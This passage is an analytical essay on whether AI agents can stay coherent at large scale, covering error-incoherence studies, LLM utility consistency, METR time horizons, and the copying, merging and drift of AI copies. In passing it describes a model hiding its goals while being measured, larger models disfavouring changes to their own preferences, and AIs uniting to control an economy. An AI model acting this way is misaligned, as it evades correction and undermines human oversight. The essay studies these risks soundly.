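Programs C and D in the table illustrate the main objection. C is almost perfect but counts as completely incoherent, while D is useless but counts as completely coherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same point with a rock, which is also very coherent by this definition. A commenter added that random behaviour is sometimes the best policy. For example, a rock, paper, scissors player who wants to be unpredictable should choose at random, picking each option a third of the time.

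One of the researchers replied that calling the measured quantity "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed kinds of coherence the study hadn't measured, such as how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

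The critique also objects to the paper's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". It argues that consistency stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments that varied model size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues are more cautious in their summary than in the paper's abstract. They call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the effect of long reasoning as their most robust finding.

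Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. According to the critique, experiments on these models can't support a conclusion about much more capable ones, and a model hiding its goals could look harmless and incoherent while researchers measured it. One commenter defended the paper by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, so random failures count somewhat against a system having such a goal. The commenter still thought the evidence was extremely weak.

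Critics have also pointed out that error-incoherence mixes several kinds of failure. Suppose an AI agent plans routes for the delivery firm and sends a lorry over a weak bridge. It may have lost track of a weight limit it read thousands of words earlier, never looked the limit up, or known the limit but put too much emphasis on speed. Repeating the limit just before the decision would correct the first failure, and prompting the agent to check for restrictions might correct the second. Only the third could involve conflicting aims, though it might also be a simple misjudgement.

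The finding about long tasks still holds despite these objections, at least as a correlation. When models fail after a lot of reasoning, they tend to fail differently each time, and using a larger model doesn't reliably change this. Errors can build up over a long chain of steps if nothing corrects them, much as they do between the levels of Williamson's hierarchies. But this is a problem of reliability, like that of Program B, whose forecasts vary widely even though no part of it works toward a wrong forecast.

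### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to a conflict of goals. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time. They looked for cyclic preferences, like those of the firm that kept paying to swap its van. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

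Larger models were also more unitary, in that their choices fitted a single utility function better. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences, particularly strong ones, had reversed. A goal that its holder doesn't want revised is less like an assigned objective and more like an independent one. But the model as a whole holds this preference, rather than a part that competes with the whole, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes.

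Two replies from 2026 question how much these preferences mean. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first. For example, a model that would rather protect 100 hectares of forest than build a museum should also choose 200 hectares over the museum. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each better than the last, and compared every outcome with 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if moving up the ladder never made it less likely to choose the ladder's outcome over the alternative.

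Across 16 combinations of model and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. The models had little trouble understanding the ladders, since they picked the better of two outcomes on the same ladder about 97 percent of the time. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
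| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so consistency didn't simply rise with size. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. They also conclude that reasoning matters more than size. Reasoning helped all three of these models, but another model, GLM-4.5, scored 71 percent with it and 80 percent without.

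The test is demanding because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Each ladder has six steps, so if a model got each step right 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 61 percent of comparisons. A pass rate near 60 percent is therefore compatible with preferences that are correct at most steps. But it shows that the small number of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' data doesn't guarantee consistency when the options change slightly.

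In the second reply, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models act on what they say they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest with 94 percent accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. If the preferences worked as goals, the models should have written better when winning would fund an outcome they had ranked highly.

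Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time when the instructions simply stressed trying hard. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the sponsor's plans could affect their work. But their ranking of the outcomes didn't seem to motivate them.

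If a model ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't work any harder for the ones it ranks highly, the ranking is weak evidence of a goal. This weakens both Mazeika and colleagues' case that larger models are more unitary agents and any attempt to use inconsistent answers as evidence of competing goals. For example, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function fitted six models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so they may just have been estimating badly.

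### The length of tasks that models can finish

A model that often changed direction would have trouble finishing long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the ability to finish such tasks with the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

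Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

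Suppose that fatal errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work in a task. A model with a five-hour horizon then has a 13 percent chance of a fatal error in each hour, and would finish only one 40-hour task in 256. A model with a 40-hour horizon has a 1.7 percent chance per hour. So in less than a year, models became about eight times less likely to make a fatal error in a given hour's worth of work, either because they made fewer errors or because they repaired more of them.

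Real failures don't follow such a simple pattern. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks were evidently beyond it. If we score each attempt as a pass or a failure, and assume the model passed half its attempts at the mixed third, variance would make up only a sixth of the total error. A model can fail a task every time but in a different way each time, so this doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues. But it does mean that measures of consistency can give very different results depending on how finely researchers distinguish between failures.

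The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in estimating how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

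METR also mostly tests work that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Developers also trained newer models differently from older ones, so longer horizons don't show that size alone made models more coherent. Longer horizons are still evidence against a low limit on the size of a coherent agent, because models became better at keeping a long piece of work directed at one result over the same period that developers made them much more capable.

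### Voices in a single chain of reasoning

When a model reasons at length, the text it produces can read like an argument among several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason, asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective, and raised and settled disagreements far more often than ordinary chat models did. The perspectives also seemed to differ in personality and expertise. Two of Kim's coauthors, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also co-wrote the essay that rejects the idea of one titanic mind.

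The dialogue appears to help. In a smaller reasoning model, the researchers found an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!", and strengthened it. The model's accuracy in an arithmetic game rose from 27 to 55 percent. In another experiment, they rewarded a model only for accuracy, and it began to use conversational reasoning more often.

This supports the view that a capable mind benefits from several perspectives, as Ngo argued in his reply about chess programs, but it is much weaker evidence that the perspectives are subagents with their own objectives. Suppose a model is trying to make 24 from four numbers, and one voice proposes an answer while another objects that it uses the 7 twice. Both serve the same objective, which is to find a correct answer. The training does not push either voice toward a different objective, because it rewards the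 result of the whole conversation, much as Clune and colleagues' program scored whole networks.

The voices may also be a way of writing that the model learned from human debates. Counting them wouldn't show whether they are separate agents, because Lee and colleagues' formal model lets us divide any agent into as many subagents as we like. A voice with an independent objective would keep pushing for the same result even after the others showed that it made the answer worse, or would try to take over more of the reasoning, like the nanotechnology subsystem in Sotala's example. Kim and colleagues measured differences in personality and expertise, but two advisers can differ in both while wanting the same thing.

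## Arguments about which limits carry over to advanced AI

Even advisers who want the same thing have to tell each other what they know, and developers may be able to make this much easier for AI systems than it is for people. They can copy a model as often as they like and share its *weights* (parameters), so that what one copy learns in training reaches all the others. They could let copies exchange activations directly instead of writing text. They could also merge two AI systems, either by combining their weights or by building a successor that pursues the goals of both.

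The table shows which of these methods would weaken each main cause of a size limit.

| Cause of the limit | What would weaken it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Copying one AI, or merging the goals of several | Goals that put each copy's own interests first, and goals that change with experience |
| Slow transfer of context | Shared weights and direct exchange of internal states | The work of taking in what arrives |
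| A leader's limited attention | Copying the leader | The work of combining what the copies conclude |
| Costly checking | Copying, which leaves fewer motives to check, and access to internal states, which makes hidden plans easier to find | Mistakes that every copy makes |
| Signal delay | None of these methods, though copies can act locally while they wait | The whole delay |

### Merging goals and copying workers

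Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thinks conflicts of interest account for almost all the cost of coordinating people inside a company. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered whether two AIs that want to cooperate should trade or merge, and compared them to two companies facing the same choice. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

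Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes such a merger as combining two utility functions, which would build something like Harsanyi's weighted sum into a single agent. If two AIs hand everything to a successor and shut down, neither remains to back out of the deal. But each would have a reason to misstate its goals before the merger, so the other would need a way to verify them. Millidge thinks cryptography might provide one. Dai has also noted that an AI that lets a particular person shut it down could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the successor would have to either accept that person's control or refuse it.

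Copying an AI avoids the need to negotiate. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what its chief executive wants, which doesn't require them to have explicit utility functions. The company would save what other companies spend on auditing and on supervising employees with their own interests, so it could grow much larger.

Dai also gives reasons why it would want to. One is that monopolies in different industries can gain by merging. Suppose one company has a monopoly on vans and another on deliveries, and neither has any other costs. At a price of *P* pounds per delivery, customers send (12 − *P*) thousand parcels a day. The van company does best by charging £6 per parcel, and the delivery company then does best by charging £9. Customers send 3,000 parcels, and the companies make £27,000 between them. If the companies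 merge, their best price is £6, customers send 6,000 parcels, and profit rises to £36,000.

On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thought some countries might nationalise their industries and put them under a single AI to outcompete countries that wouldn't.

In a comment on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that copies would still know different things. Dai answered that moving information between honest copies should be much easier than dealing with people who exploit what others don't know. That seems right for most work, but then his argument removes only some of the economists' limits. Unlike McAfee and McMillan's managers, copies of one obedient AI wouldn't keep gains for themselves, but they would still face the delay in Van Zandt and Radner's model.

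Copying also removes conflict only if every copy wants the same outcome. Copies of a manager who wants the firm to prosper will agree on which depot should get the last spare van, but copies of the Leeds manager, who wants a large fleet for himself, will each want the van for their own depot.

### A leader with thousands of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how such a company might work in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he is only 25 percent sure his account is roughly right. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees directly. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai, which could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central version would keep learning from the copies through summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights.

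Copying gives the leader more working hours, but a copy in Leeds doesn't learn what a copy in Bristol learns. If a decision depends on what all 30,000 know, the firm has to combine their reports. Combining them two at a time, as in Radner's model, takes 15 rounds. That is three working weeks if people need a day for each round, or 15 seconds if AI copies need a second. The delay still grows with the size of the firm, but any limit it creates can move and could be far higher than for people. As with faster computers, part of the advantage disappears if rivals speed up too.

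Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because an AI could send its internal state to an exact copy of itself without losing anything. But he also expects most copies to be specialists, trained for work such as running data centres. Specialists would no longer be exact copies, so one may have trouble using another's internal state. Millidge is more optimistic and expects different AIs to represent the world in similar enough ways to communicate directly.

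Even if copies could share information perfectly, each would receive too much to take in. If 30,000 copies each produced a million tokens a day and shared all of them, every copy would receive 30 billion tokens a day, so someone would have to decide what to leave out. Patel suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel may even help, because it forces the sender to turn information into an insight.

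A very large firm could afford to spend more on its central decisions. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, since one good strategic decision could be worth billions. The information gap between shareholders and management would then widen, because the AIs running the company would know almost everything about it while shareholders would know no more than they do today. The conflict of interest that copying removes inside the firm could reappear between the firm and its owners.

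### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

Patel's central AI would have to learn what thousands of people on the spot know, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no planner could do. In the 1930s, economists including Oskar Lange argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that nobody could gather the information. Much of it concerns a particular place and moment, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. People often can't put this knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the board. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it.

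Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument if AI can collect the knowledge and process it. In their model, a headquarters and its local managers all put effort into making the business more valuable, and what each of them can expect to gain depends on who owns assets such as a café and its ovens. Two numbers describe the assets:

- λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the assets together.
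- α is the share of the value of extra effort that a manager could achieve without headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that with two managers, central ownership is better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of effort and α is the share of the value a manager could achieve alone. If that share is a fifth, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable for central ownership to be better.

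This assumes that headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge. If that knowledge exists only in her head, the café is worthless to headquarters without her. Owning the café then gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes and doesn't weaken headquarters' incentives, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's conclusion, and AI undermines it by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy.

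The second part of the model concerns attention. If headquarters can process only *K* of the firm's *N* assets, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and the capacity to process ten, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI let headquarters process all 100, a factor of 1.2 would be enough. If the firm then doubled in size without adding capacity, the required factor would double too. The limit on size in this model therefore depends on whether processing capacity keeps up with the firm. The model may also understate the case for central control, because a business that fails this test could still do better under central ownership.

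The advantage of local ownership in this model comes entirely from the managers' self-interest. A manager who owns the café works harder because she can expect to keep more of the gains. A copy of headquarters' AI would work just as hard whoever owned the café, so replacing the managers with copies would remove the advantage.

Companies began to centralise such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock. But cookie shops in different towns rarely affect one another, so these cases show that a central system can make many local decisions, not that it can make one very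 complicated joint decision.

Some knowledge may remain unavailable to advanced AI. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times), the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that Hayek had in mind knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", which even an extremely powerful language model might be unable to use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, though they expect this weakness to shrink.

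Knowledge can also move from the centre to local owners. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, observes that the headquarters of a restaurant chain often has skills that its local owners lack, such as forecasting demand and managing supplies. If AI gave the owners those skills, they might leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where the assets strongly affect one another. Goldfarb's argument is therefore strongest for businesses that have little need for joint decisions.

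In 1920, Ludwig von Mises made a different argument against planning, one that collecting more data doesn't answer. He held that factories and machines have no market prices if nobody owns them privately, so a planner can't tell how best to use them. A single AI that owned everything could calculate internal prices, as the coordinator did for the routing and forecasting programs, but those prices would depend on the AI's own estimate of what was valuable. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, similarly worries that a firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them. A firm that ran the entire economy would have no competitors to show it what it was doing badly.

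### Cheaper trade and cheaper organisation

Millidge argued in a talk in December 2025 and in essays in 2026 that easier communication should produce minds that are more specialised and less able to manage alone. Human brains exchange so little information that each one has to do its own perceiving, learning and planning. AIs could exchange far more, so an AI that needed to read a contract could load that skill from another AI, much as most people now buy food instead of growing it.

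But cheaper communication also makes it easier to organise work inside one agent, as Coase's footnote on the telephone implied. Suppose the delivery firm can buy route planning from an outside company, which costs £10 a day in haggling and checking, or do it in-house, which costs £12 a day in supervision. If AI halves both costs, the firm will still buy from outside. If AI halves the first to £5 but cuts the second by three quarters to £3, the firm will bring the work in-house. The firm's choice therefore depends on how far each cost falls. Millidge notes that past improvements in communication made firms and states larger instead of splitting them into tiny contractors.

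Millidge thinks the two outcomes become the same in the limit. If thousands of specialised firms could deal with one another at almost no cost, they would coordinate so closely that an observer could treat them as one agent. This is doubtful if the firms have different goals, since two traders can reach a deal instantly and still want different prices. Cheap trade could make a group very efficient, but the group would be a single agent only if its members' goals also converged.

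If they do, Millidge expects agency to move from the parts to the whole. A liver cell can no longer live without the body it belongs to, and the parts of a "supermind" would likewise lose the power to own resources, choose their goals or control what they learn. The supermind could still contain an enormous variety of specialists.

Whether this happens depends on what Millidge calls the *internalization gap*, which is whatever benefit of separate minds a single mind can't reproduce internally. If the gap is zero, a supermind can imitate or absorb anything that outsiders do well. If it is large, some minds will do better by staying separate.

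*Frequency-dependent selection*, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common, could keep minds separate. For example, if nearly every delivery firm used the same AI and sent its vans out at eight, a rival that started at six would have empty roads. As more firms copied the rival, the roads at six would fill and the advantage would disappear. This kind of competition keeps several strategies in use, and stronger competition can make the mixture more stable.

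Millidge thinks the force would fail if greater intelligence helped against every opponent, because the most intelligent agent could use any strategy that a less intelligent one could, including starting at six. This holds only if extra intelligence is worth the resources it uses and strategies work for whoever copies them. Many strategies don't. For example, someone who gives the same orders as a president won't get the same results. Millidge used to expect specialised AIs to become more important, but now thinks the success of general models has largely refuted this.

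Even if frequency-dependent selection persists, it makes a world controlled by one agent less likely but doesn't count against very large agents. Two or three competing superminds could each be unitary and far larger than any company.

### Services and societies of agents

Millidge's supermind is one way to organise many specialised AIs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes another, in which many services each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or developing a new service. A translation service can be extremely intelligent and have no goal beyond finishing the text. Drexler argues that even if every service has a consistent utility function, the system they form need not have one. For example, a client can ask one service for a plan and pay a competitor to find faults in the plan. Calling the two services a single agent would obscure the fact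 that the client can consult either one separately.

This shows that highly capable AI doesn't have to be one large agent, but not that such an agent is impossible. Drexler accepts that people could combine services to build one. The client's organisation may also already act as a single agent. If the delivery firm has one AI propose routes and another look for flaws in them, the two are assigned opposite objectives, but both serve the firm.

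According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Drexler's original report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. Shared weights make a unitary agent cheaper to build, but developers don't have to build one, because they can give the same model separate roles by changing its instructions.

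Evans and colleagues expect many AI agents rather than one because, they argue, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways for minds to work together, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand the economy the accounts helped run. Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to split into copies when a problem is hard, give the copies different tasks, and recombine when the problem is solved.

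Patel predicts almost the same behaviour inside his unified company. The disagreement is mostly about whether the copies will hold on to goals of their own when it is time to recombine, and the historical pattern can't settle that, because the scribe and his king had no way to merge. Evans and colleagues also recommend dividing power on purpose. For instance, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. That is advice about what to build, and it would matter most if AI systems would otherwise tend to unite.

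### How suddenly AIs might unite

Matthew Barnett, who studies the economic effects of AI, agrees that AIs may come to coordinate much better than people do, but he expects the change to be gradual. Today's AIs can't simply merge into a single agent. If their coordination improves step by step, people will see control becoming more concentrated and can pull back before the harm is extreme. Barnett also expects people to hand control of the world to AIs while AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. AIs with different goals would then still have good reasons to use laws and trade, since these are usually less wasteful than fighting, even for the powerful.

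One reply was that gradual progress doesn't prevent AIs from eventually acting as one agent. That is true, but Barnett's main point is about how much warning people would get. A better objection is that a small improvement in coordination can make an agent much larger. In Williamson's model, the optimal firm became a thousand times larger when the share of the leader's intention that survives each level of the hierarchy rose from 95 to about 96.5 percent. A real firm would need time to build data centres and take over its rivals, so there would be some warning, but perhaps less than the slow improvement in coordination would suggest.

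### Copies that share mistakes and copies that drift apart

A company made of copies would have trouble noticing some of its own errors. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will all miss only one in a thousand, but three identical copies that read the same document may all miss the same one in ten. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers from one model removed most of its random errors but none of its consistent ones.

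The company could reduce this problem by using models with different training that all pursue one objective, so a need for different opinions doesn't by itself require different goals. But an independent rival can also try an idea that the company has rejected. Millidge mentions exploration outside a supermind's control as a possible lasting benefit of separate minds. He also suggests that a supermind might imitate it by letting some parts work almost independently for a while and then reabsorbing them. The simulations of temporary division suggest that this could work well, provided the parts cooperate when it is time to rejoin.

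They might not, because copies stop being identical as they learn. While a model's weights stay fixed, two copies differ only in the text they have read, and a new session removes the difference. If copies change their own weights as they work, the differences build up. A company could regularly reset its workers to one exact copy, as Reddy did with the training sites, but it would lose whatever they had learned since the last reset unless it merged their knowledge first.

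Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance per year of acquiring a goal that conflicts with the company's. A company with a thousand copies will have about one new case a year, and a company with a million will have about a thousand. The proportion is the same, so size alone doesn't make the larger company less coherent if its ability to find and repair these copies grows at the same rate. Millidge compares finding and repairing them to a body's defences against cancer.

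Copies are much harder to correct when they are far away. If nobody corrected them for a thousand years, about 63 percent would have acquired a conflicting goal. Millidge reasons that an agent wanting to settle another star would have to rely on copies that acted for years between messages, and might not send them if it expected them to change too much. The size of such an agent would then depend on how long its copies could keep its goals without correction.
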